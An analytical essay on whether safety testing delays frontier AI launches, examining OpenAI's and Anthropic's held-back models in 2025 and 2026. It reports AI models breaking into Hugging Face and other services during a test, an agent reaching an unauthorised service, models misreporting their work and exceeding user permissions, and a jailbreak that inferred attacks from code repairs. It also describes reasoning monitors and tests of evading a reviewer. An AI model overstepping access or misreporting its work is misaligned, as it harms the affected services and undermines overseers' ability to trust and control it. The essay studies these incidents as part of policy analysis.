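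Researchers and testers generally describe testing periods as too short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators still get days rather than weeks. They list interference with release schedules among the drawbacks of longer access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that their time had recently fallen from weeks to days (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limits, so they could not use all the time they were given.

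Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how little power an outside tester may have over the date. Apollo Research received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It expected that designing suitable experiments would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, so a formal assessment from Apollo was not a condition of release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern inside the British government.

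Outside testers depend on the developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Testers can therefore hardly insist on more time. This makes short access periods good evidence that outside testing seldom sets a launch date, but much weaker evidence about internal testing, which can start months earlier and which managers may take more seriously.

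Some evaluators now want outside testing to start during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, before anyone considers launching it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test. If developers allowed this earlier testing, outsiders could study a model for half a year and still have only a few days with the final version.

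## OpenAI's safety delays of 2025 and 2026

Three models that OpenAI said it was holding back for safety have enough of a public record to examine: an open-weight model from 2025, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which was never released. These cases are more useful than the length of a testing period, which doesn't show what a company would do if the tests went badly.

### The open-weight model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. OpenAI normally keeps them on its own servers and lets people use the model over the internet. In March 2025 Sam Altman said the company would publish the weights of a new language model, so that anyone could download, run and alter it. OpenAI hadn't published a language model's weights since GPT-2 in 2019.

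The model was due in early summer. On 10 June Altman wrote on X that it would come later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. He didn't mention safety. OpenAI then planned to launch in the week of 14 July, but on Friday 11 July Altman postponed the launch again. He said the company needed to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and that he didn't know how long this would take. OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 18 to 22 days late depending on which day of the planned week we count from.

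Altman's explanation was that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", and this justifies a higher standard. When someone finds a jailbreak in a model on OpenAI's servers, the company can retrain the refusals, tighten a misuse classifier, ban the account or switch the model off. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. The owner of the copy can leave out the classifiers and train the refusals away, often cheaply. OpenAI's usual practice of launching a model and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge therefore doesn't work for weights it has already released.

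Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous ability that the tests missed. If the model runs only on OpenAI's servers, the danger might last a month before someone notices and the company blocks it. If the weights are published, it might last three years, until better free models make the old one irrelevant. The expected exposure is 0.01 months in the first case and 0.36 months in the second. If three more weeks of testing would catch the same share of faults in both cases, they would prevent 36 times as much expected exposure for the model with published weights.

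*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI's main test. Researchers imitated a well-equipped attacker by training the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises. Even then, the model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below "High" in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

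This was a more demanding test than OpenAI had been giving its newest models. The *Financial Times* had reported that April that the company was not fine-tuning those models to look for dangers. It isn't clear how much of the new work took place after 11 July. Training environments like these take more than a few days to build, so the researchers had probably started earlier and used the extra weeks to finish the runs, respond to the reviewers and study the results.

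The delay may have had other causes. On the day Altman announced it, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, and some people suspected that OpenAI wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison. But three weeks is enough time to polish a model and probably not enough to make it much better, and Aidan Clark, who led the open-weight work, called the model's capabilities phenomenal at the time. He also wanted a model that OpenAI could be proud of "along every axis", which might cover more than safety. OpenAI may also have wanted to release the model close to GPT-5, which followed two days later.

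Still, safety work probably determined this launch date. OpenAI dropped its planned launch week only days beforehand, gave a safety reason, and later published a serious test that matched that reason. The test also seems to have been meant for safety rather than to improve the product, since ordinary customers would never notice how a model behaves after a malicious expert has retrained it.

The delay also cost OpenAI unusually little money, because it was giving the model away and the model was only about as good as o4-mini, which the company had been selling since April. A company might well delay a free model for three weeks because of an irreversible risk and still refuse to delay a flagship that brings in revenue.

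### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). Astra was not involved, but OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training while securing its research systems.

On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches this level if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help.

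| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned RL run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
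| 3 September | Opened Astra to a limited set of organisations |

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that ChatGPT subscribers, businesses and developers would get the model "in the coming days". By the definition used here, the launch therefore came a few days after 3 September, slightly later than the table suggests.

#### The work done in August

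OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing. It planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. It also tested and strengthened the safeguards customers would encounter. Accounts that look risky now get a model that refuses more kinds of requests, and a monitor reads the model's reasoning and can stop a task that seems unauthorised.

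On 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model therefore fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. But a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 minus 0.915 to the power of 10). Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also used classifiers and account checks.

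The company also tested for the behaviour that had caused trouble in July. It gave the models very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action it attempted.

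All these figures compare Astra with an older model, so they don't show how much Astra improved during the delay, between early August and early September. Some of the improvement must have come before the delay, because OpenAI credits Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining. The account checks and the production monitor are more likely to have needed finishing in August, though OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch since February.

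#### Whether there was a date to miss

OpenAI never announced a launch date for Astra. On 7 August Axios described the timing as unclear. On 1 September, two days before the first release, OpenAI still declined to give a time frame, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

OpenAI probably had an internal plan for an earlier release. A White House official told Axios in August that the company had informed the administration of "their plans to delay the release", which makes little sense unless it had some earlier timing in mind. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had delayed parts of both the development and the release. Neither statement shows how firm the original plan was. It could have been anything from a booked date to a vague intention to launch in August.

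Safety work delayed Astra by roughly 41 days at most. That figure assumes that Astra would otherwise have launched on the day OpenAI announced the possible Critical rating, 27 days before it first opened the model to customers, and that the earlier pause in training delayed the launch by a full two weeks. Both assumptions are extreme. Companies rarely launch a model on the day they find out what it can do, and a pause in training doesn't always delay the launch. In the invented schedule, a two-week pause would delay the launch by only one week, from week 12 to week 13, because testing had a week of slack. OpenAI had also released its previous flagship, GPT-5.6, on 9 July, and a gap of eight weeks between flagships doesn't suggest a long delay to the second.

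The total shouldn't include the hold on the largest RL run. OpenAI intended that run for future versions of Astra, so the hold couldn't have delayed this version and may even have freed some chips for it.

#### Other things that could have set the date

A shortage of computing capacity is the most plausible alternative explanation for the delay. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If OpenAI expected this demand, it might have wanted a few more weeks to find chips. But it ran short of capacity within about a week of the launch, and it would presumably have waited longer if capacity had been the reason for the delay.

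Government testing may also explain the timing. A full 30-day review under June's voluntary scheme, starting on 7 August, would have ended on 6 September, about when paying customers were due to get Astra. This may be a coincidence, since Axios reported that companies had seen a framework for the scheme only that week and still didn't know how long reviews would take. Government testing would still count as safety work, but the date would then have come from officials rather than from OpenAI's own standards.

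Others thought that OpenAI was responding to pressure from its staff and the rest of the industry. Fortune (2026) found that some people credited the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which both companies had endorsed. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), however, OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of its standards and not simply a reaction to the July break-in. These accounts disagree about why OpenAI did the safety work, but such work can delay a launch whatever the company's motive.

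A better reason for doubt is that OpenAI seems to have hurried at the end. It was still carrying out a new wave of red-teaming on 1 September, two days before it let the first customers in. It also warned that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run, and might interrupt legitimate work that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. With more time, its engineers could have made the safeguards more accurate. But OpenAI chose to launch with safeguards that blocked too much and adjust them later, while keeping the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. It let customers' convenience suffer rather than lower its safety standard.

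Safety work very probably delayed Astra. OpenAI told the government about the delay before it had any success to advertise, its framework required new safeguards, and the company launched Astra almost as soon as it judged them sufficient. If so, safety work delayed the launch by between one and 41 days, which is about as precise an estimate as the public evidence allows.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

This case had a clearer plan and a less ambiguous result. Zeff reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had intended to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex within days or weeks, aiming for October. The model wrote better than its predecessors and could complete more hard tasks without help. But it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting honestly and at staying within what users had authorised, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

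Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In the statement that Beaumont reported, she linked its faults to its greater persistence, a strength that OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps an assistant finish difficult tasks, but it can also lead the assistant to carry on when it lacks permission.

#### Delayed or scrapped

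Some news reports had described a delay, the word the Associated Press used, and others a cancellation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* suggested both, since "holds off" implies a delay but the summary said that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model.

OpenAI's later launches show that it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which never came out. The day after the news, OpenAI released a smaller model from the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol, which Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, described as the first of the 6.1 series to reach the public. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, OpenAI still listed GPT-6 Astra as its most intelligent model. The next Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, and Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, named GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor.

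It is unclear how much of the work OpenAI discarded. Version numbers are marketing decisions, so GPT-6.2 Astra could be the result of training the cancelled model further. If so, OpenAI cancelled a product but only delayed the underlying model, and the Associated Press was less wrong than it appears. Zeff's report that the company would turn to the safety of future, more capable models is consistent with either possibility.

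#### Safety failure or product defect

The faults were both a safety problem and a commercial one, as they are with any model that misreports its own work. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. No carmaker would treat that as only a safety matter or only a commercial one. Baronchelli added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

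The safeguards OpenAI had built for Astra make the two even harder to separate. When the monitor flags a possible unauthorised action, it pauses the task and may ask the user to review it, or stops the task altogether if the customer is using the model through OpenAI's API. A model that often attempts unauthorised actions would therefore keep interrupting its users, so the safety fault would also make the product irritating to use.

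A company that cared only about sales might well have launched GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better at the long, independent tasks that customers pay most for, and OpenAI could have documented the faults and relied on the monitor. OpenAI cancelled it instead. This was consistent with its September report on Astra, which described monitoring as a second layer of defence that couldn't replace good alignment, and with its aim for future models never to trigger the monitor.

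However, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though its tests had found the model more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which is also a step backwards in honesty. The step may have been much smaller, or the model may have made up for it by staying within its permissions. But OpenAI evidently doesn't require a new model to be at least as honest as the last one, and it hasn't explained its standard clearly enough for outsiders to check that it applied the same one to GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, who welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, made a similar complaint. He told the Science Media Centre that people need a way to find out how such decisions are made, and that they shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

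#### What the cancellation cost in time

OpenAI aimed to give customers a new Astra in October but delivered it on 17 November. The delay was between 17 and 47 days, depending on when in October OpenAI would have delivered it.

Safety work may not have delayed GPT-6.2 itself, because OpenAI releases models so quickly that it may have planned a November launch all along. But if OpenAI took people off GPT-6.2 to investigate the faults, or if GPT-6.2 is the repaired model, most of the 17 to 47 days could be delay caused by safety work.

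In either case, the short gap between models made GPT-6.1 Astra easier to cancel. If repairing and retesting it had taken five weeks, as in the invented schedule, it would have been ready in early November, two weeks before a better model replaced it, and hardly worth launching. GPT-6.1 Sol had also just given customers close to GPT-6 Astra's performance for a fifth of the price. A developer that releases one flagship a year would lose far more by canceling it.

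This suggests a commercial explanation, that OpenAI dropped the model because it was redundant. Chips were scarce, and an expensive model with a short life would have been a poor use of them. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. But this explanation doesn't account for the timing. OpenAI was still aiming for October until shortly before it cancelled, and it had known about its chip supply and its plans for later models well before then. The safety tests are the more obvious source of new information.

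The news also came at a convenient time for OpenAI, the day before its annual developer conference and a White House meeting on AI, where looking responsible would have helped. This might explain why OpenAI gave interviews about a model the public had never seen. It explains the decision itself less well, since announcing the model could have impressed developers at least as much.

Of the three cases, this one is the best evidence that safety testing can overrule a launch plan at OpenAI. The company planned to launch the model in October but never did, because of the test results. Since the model never launched, the case isn't strictly an example of safety work setting a launch date.

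### The training pauses and their cost

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra during another pause. On 20 September an AI agent in one of its training environments reached an outside service that it wasn't allowed to use, and the company stopped training its newest models for 11 days. Beaumont quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the pause covered training, evaluations of the newest models, and any other use of them that involved tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services continued as normal. Instead of restarting the training run in which the incident had happened, OpenAI decided to begin a new one with more alignment work built in.

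The pause probably didn't stop GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI already had the model and had found its faults in testing. If the ban on evaluations applied to this model, though, staff couldn't have retested a repaired version until about 1 October, which would have made an October launch difficult. A company that pauses its research for safety may also have to pause some of its safety tests. OpenAI seems to have recognised this in August, when it moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first.

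GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely to have been affected. It came out almost seven weeks after the pause ended, so OpenAI may still have been training it in September. The pause itself could have delayed the model by at most about 11 days. If the abandoned run was meant to produce that model, OpenAI also lost the weeks it had already spent on the run.

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later claimed that its pauses had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. The company has an interest in saying so, because a larger sacrifice earns it more credit. But some of the setback is easy to believe. The August and September pauses total 25 days, although each covered only part of the company's training, and the largest RL run was on hold for longer than the first pause.

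The monitoring keeps adding to OpenAI's computing costs after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power a monitored model uses to produce output. RL requires a lot of output because the model has to attempt each task before it can be rewarded. Suppose a run would take ten weeks on a fixed number of chips, with half of the computing power used for the model's attempts and half for updating the model. Adding 20% to the first half would extend the run to 11 weeks. For a company short of chips, this is a permanent delay of one week in every ten, which would never appear in the news as a safety delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI wouldn't charge customers for the monitoring.

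How much time OpenAI lost relative to its rivals depends on what they did in the meantime. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said in August it didn't need to slow down. If Anthropic trained at full speed throughout OpenAI's two-week pause, OpenAI lost up to two weeks relative to it. By early September, Anthropic had announced its own training pause, which would have offset some of that loss.

Altman wrote in August that OpenAI would coordinate with others on safety standards but act alone in the meantime, and that it expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress". Readers of *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* were sceptical. One pointed out that the company had paused only some of its training, for only two weeks, and another brought up its finances. A company short of money or chips does lose less by pausing, because it couldn't have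 used the time as fully. But OpenAI can't have saved much by keeping expensive research systems partly idle while its engineers rebuilt them, and in September it gave up a training run and a finished model.

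## Anthropic's held-back models

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI promising to build a more responsible company, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek profile of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If safety work sets launch dates anywhere, it should at Anthropic. The company also has a long record of holding models back, which it says began with its first model.

### The first Claude

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months. He said the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure of its safety properties, and it didn't want to start a race. Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023. Six months before that is mid-September 2022, about 11 weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

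Testing could address only one of Anthropic's two reasons for waiting, its uncertainty about safety. Faster tests might have brought the launch forward, but Anthropic could also have finished every test in October and still waited because it feared starting a race. That fear mostly went away when ChatGPT's launch started one. Anthropic then took another 15 weeks to launch Claude, which it may have spent on safety work, on finding computers, or on turning a research model into something it could sell.

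This was probably the most expensive safety delay any developer has described, because Anthropic gave up the chance to launch something like ChatGPT first. But nobody knew in September 2022 how popular such a product would be, so Anthropic can't have properly weighed the lost business when it chose to wait.

Amodei told this story more than two years later, and it makes the company look good, but Anthropic also described the decision in March 2023. It wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it. On that account, the wait would be closer to a year than to six months, depending on when the model was good enough to launch.

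### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The best-documented delay is also the shortest. In mid-February 2025, days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of the safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people create biological weapons. The staff who test Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities were at a security conference in Santa Cruz. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, they shut themselves in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts and ran tests while Amodei joined by video. They offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the launch on schedule. Amodei replied that they wouldn't do a good job that way and told them to take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it "a little later than expected".

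So the date moved, though not far. If the 72-hour estimate was right, the more careful testing cost three or four days.

The tests clearly determined the launch date, since the staff had offered to finish them sooner and launch on schedule. It is also hard to find a commercial motive for the delay, which Amodei called "painful". Customers would never have noticed whether the model could help with a biological weapon, competitors were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

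Yet even the testers, who worked on safety at a company known for it, began by trying to fit the tests to the launch date, the habit Saunders described at OpenAI. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections if the model crossed a danger threshold, but Amodei, the chief executive, had to overrule the testers to spend a week on the tests rather than three days. A less patient chief executive could have followed the same policy and launched on time.

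The case also doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept a longer delay. If the tests had gone badly, Anthropic would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers, or hold it back until stronger protections were ready. That might have taken months, and Anthropic's willingness to wait half a week doesn't mean it would have waited that long.

### Claude Opus 4

Three months later, Anthropic did need the stronger protections. It launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under what was then called AI Safety Level 3, the safeguards its policy required once a model could significantly help someone make or use such a weapon. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule it out.

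There seems to be no public account of Opus 4's launch being delayed for these safeguards. Bloomberg Businessweek reported before the launch that Anthropic expected to reach the new level soon, "perhaps imminently", and had already begun strengthening its protections. The scare over Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given the company about three months' warning. The safeguards were probably ready in time because staff had started early, as a well-run safety policy is supposed to ensure.

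Delays elsewhere may also have helped the safeguards work. The magazine reported that Anthropic, like Google, Meta and OpenAI, had fallen behind its projected timeline for its most expensive line of models. If Opus 4 was late because it wasn't yet good enough, the people building safeguards had more time than originally planned.

### Mythos and the question of computing capacity

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. By the definition used here, the April release was restricted and the launch was in June.

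Amodei says wider access had to wait for safeguards against people using the model for hacking. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic didn't have enough computers to offer such a large model to everyone. If they were right, Anthropic gave up almost nothing by restricting access, because it couldn't have served the excluded customers anyway.

The way Anthropic released the two models favours Amodei's account. Fable 5 came with classifiers that blocked requests for help with hacking, which Anthropic wouldn't have needed if its only problem had been a shortage of chips. Anthropic also chose early users who could use Mythos to make software more secure. A company that was only short of chips would more likely start with the customers who pay most, as OpenAI did when it offered GPT-4.5 to its $200 subscribers first. But Anthropic certainly needed more computing capacity, since it rented a whole data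 centre from SpaceX.

None of this shows what set the June date, because Anthropic needed both the safeguards and the chips. If the classifiers were ready in mid-May but the chips only in June, Amodei could truthfully say that Anthropic had waited for safeguards, and the sceptics would still be right that the chips set the date. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said which was ready last. The wait lasted roughly two months, so safety work delayed general access by at most about that long, and possibly not at all.

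The government ordered Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, and Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, counts twenty days before they were back on the market. Officials objected to a jailbreak in which someone gave the model a piece of software to repair and then worked out from the repairs how to attack the original. This is hard to prevent in any model that is good at securing code, so Anthropic might never have met a strict demand to prevent it.

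The order probably affected later launch dates, because Anthropic had lost almost three weeks of sales of its best models over a weakness in its safeguards.

### Three delays in November 2026

Amodei's 30 November essay describes three delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, limited its own staff's use of one model, and put off pretraining the next one.

Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei added in brackets that this meant "pushing back some model launches". The company also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring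 and controls.

Johnson reports that the release would be six weeks late, whereas Lotz reports that pretraining was delayed by six weeks. The essay shows that Lotz is right. In the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, Amodei says Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining by six weeks, from November to January. Where he discusses releases, he doesn't say how long the delay would be. The warning that the delay could continue past January is also about pretraining, as both Lotz and ABC News report it.

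| What Anthropic delayed | Reason Amodei gave | Length | Effect on launch dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Not stated | Moved some launches |
| Full internal use of a frontier model | Further testing, stronger monitoring and controls | Not stated | Unclear |
| Pretraining of the next model | Better security for the weights, better alignment | At least six weeks | Probably a later launch, by an unknown amount |

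#### The pause in releases

The release pause is by far the most relevant of the three. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic postponed the scheduled launches of some models because the classifiers weren't ready. The delay offered little gain in product quality, since customers mostly notice a misuse classifier when it wrongly blocks them. The pause is therefore better evidence about priorities than OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults would also have annoyed users.

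However, Amodei doesn't name the models or give their original launch dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the launches were delayed by days or months, or whether the models were otherwise ready. The models could also have needed more chips or another month of training.

Anthropic also may not have chosen its standard freely. After the events of June, it had good commercial reasons to fear launching with weak classifiers. Improving a classifier is safety work even if a company does it to satisfy officials, so Anthropic's motive doesn't change the answer to what set the dates, though it does matter for predicting what the company would do if the government lost interest.

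Classifiers may not fully explain the pause. Nolan reported rumours from the weekend before the essay that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Some experts dismissed them as overblown, but on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. Amodei had denied that any safety or security incident caused the delay to pretraining, but his denial doesn't cover the pause in releases. A company whose unreleased model can find such weaknesses has an obvious reason to want better classifiers before selling it, though nobody at Anthropic has publicly connected the findings to the pause.

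#### The delay to internal use

Limiting internal use of a new model doesn't directly delay its launch, and could even speed it up if it frees chips for testing. It mainly delays later models, because Anthropic's staff use each new model to help develop the next. A month without the new model would delay that work by less than a month, since they could keep using the previous one.

Anthropic is also trying out a fixed 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on improving future models' capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building ever more capable successors without people understanding what is happening. As Lotz describes it, the wait restricts research rather than sales, so Anthropic could in principle sell a model before its own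 researchers were allowed to use it for this work.

#### The delay to pretraining

A model that begins pretraining six weeks late won't necessarily launch six weeks late, as the invented schedule illustrates. But Anthropic has committed staff as well as time. Nolan reports that in recent months it moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. These transfers make it less likely that Anthropic is just describing an ordinary gap between training runs as a safety delay. They also suggest, like OpenAI's spending on faster tests before GPT-4o, that managers expected safety work to hold up the next model.

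The transfers complicate the measurement, though. If the pretraining team has lost much of its staff, it might no longer have been able to start in November. Anyone who later asks why the model was late could then blame a shortage of engineers, even though a safety decision caused the shortage.

### What the delays cost

Amodei argues that Anthropic has often suffered for its caution. He makes this case most fully in Anthropic's October 2026 exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate known for investigating AI companies. Calvin asked what sort of company Anthropic really was after a draft bill it had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

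Calvin's nine criticisms can be grouped roughly as follows:

- Anthropic was speeding up AI development. It had its own chip design team, deals for $500 billion of computing capacity, and heavy internal spending on accelerating research, and Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks.
- It had weakened its commitments, by dropping its promise to pause in February 2026 and by writing a second, looser safety framework with no binding rules on internal use.
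- It had misjudged its public role. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as a configuration mistake, commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and proposed a bill that would override parts of state law.

Amodei replied that the chips, computing deals and research spending were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. He defended the changes to the safety rules as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last group better.

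He also listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that helped safety and cost it money. The list included support for California's AI safety law, strict biological safeguards, the delay to Mythos, a dispute with the US Department of War, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

Mythos is the only delayed launch on this list. The biological safeguards might have delayed others, but Amodei presented them as a commercial cost, which could just mean that wrongly blocked questions annoyed customers. The other items are evidence that Anthropic will give up money for its principles. They are weaker evidence that it would delay a launch, because a company can turn away Chinese customers for years and still launch every model on schedule.

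Calvin's list, on the other side of the question, has the same limitation. A company can buy $500 billion of computing capacity and still hold a model back when its classifiers fail. His most relevant item is Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, but the company delayed several models after dropping it.

Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were real and doesn't think Amodei's examples were hidden schemes. But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public can't see. He doesn't say which cases. If Mythos was one of them, Anthropic's best-known delay was at least partly forced, which is close to what the sceptics said about the chips.

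Amodei's strategy is to lead the field and pull other companies towards better practices. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei concedes a company can influence others to some extent without leading, though being ahead makes it easier. That weakens the main reason for a safety-minded company to launch on time. If Anthropic can influence its rivals from second place, a six-week delay would lose it some revenue and influence, but wouldn't defeat the strategy.

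It is hard to judge how much a six-week delay matters. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to ABC News, METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost work would equal about twelve weeks of progress at the previous year's pace.

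But Anthropic's researchers are still working, so the company is losing less than six weeks of work. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models how AI progress might unfold, estimates that the pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model's estimate is slightly low. He expects a longer delay from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic applied it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

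Lifland's estimate is compatible with Amodei's. A single model could launch five weeks late while the field's dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days late, because researchers spend the interval improving their methods and the delayed model benefits from them. The five weeks matter for launch dates, but Lifland's two or three days are more relevant to whether the delay makes anyone safer, along with whatever Anthropic achieves in security and alignment before January.

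One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn. OpenAI's two training pauses came to 25 days, against Anthropic's 42 or more, so Anthropic may have lost as little as two and a half weeks relative to OpenAI. A company can accept a delay much more easily when its main competitor has just had one too.

### The stock-market listing

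All of this happened while Anthropic was going public. It had filed its prospectus by the time Mowshowitz wrote about the Calvin exchange on 27 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81 billion.

A company about to go public has reasons to release models quickly. New models bring in revenue, investors want to see growth, and a delay might suggest trouble. Once public, the company has to report its results every quarter and explain any disappointing sales. These pressures would make a safety delay in November more impressive than one in an ordinary month.

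Other pressures pushed Anthropic towards caution, or at least towards being seen as cautious. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing. An accident with a new model soon afterwards would have been disastrous for the share price. Anthropic would also have welcomed good publicity because its shares were already struggling. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that they had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before the essay.

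The timing doesn't clearly favour either motive. Pretraining had been due to start in November, so Anthropic probably decided to delay it around the time of the listing, but Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. He could have announced it before the sale if he had meant the delay to attract buyers, but he had reason to wait if he feared their reaction.

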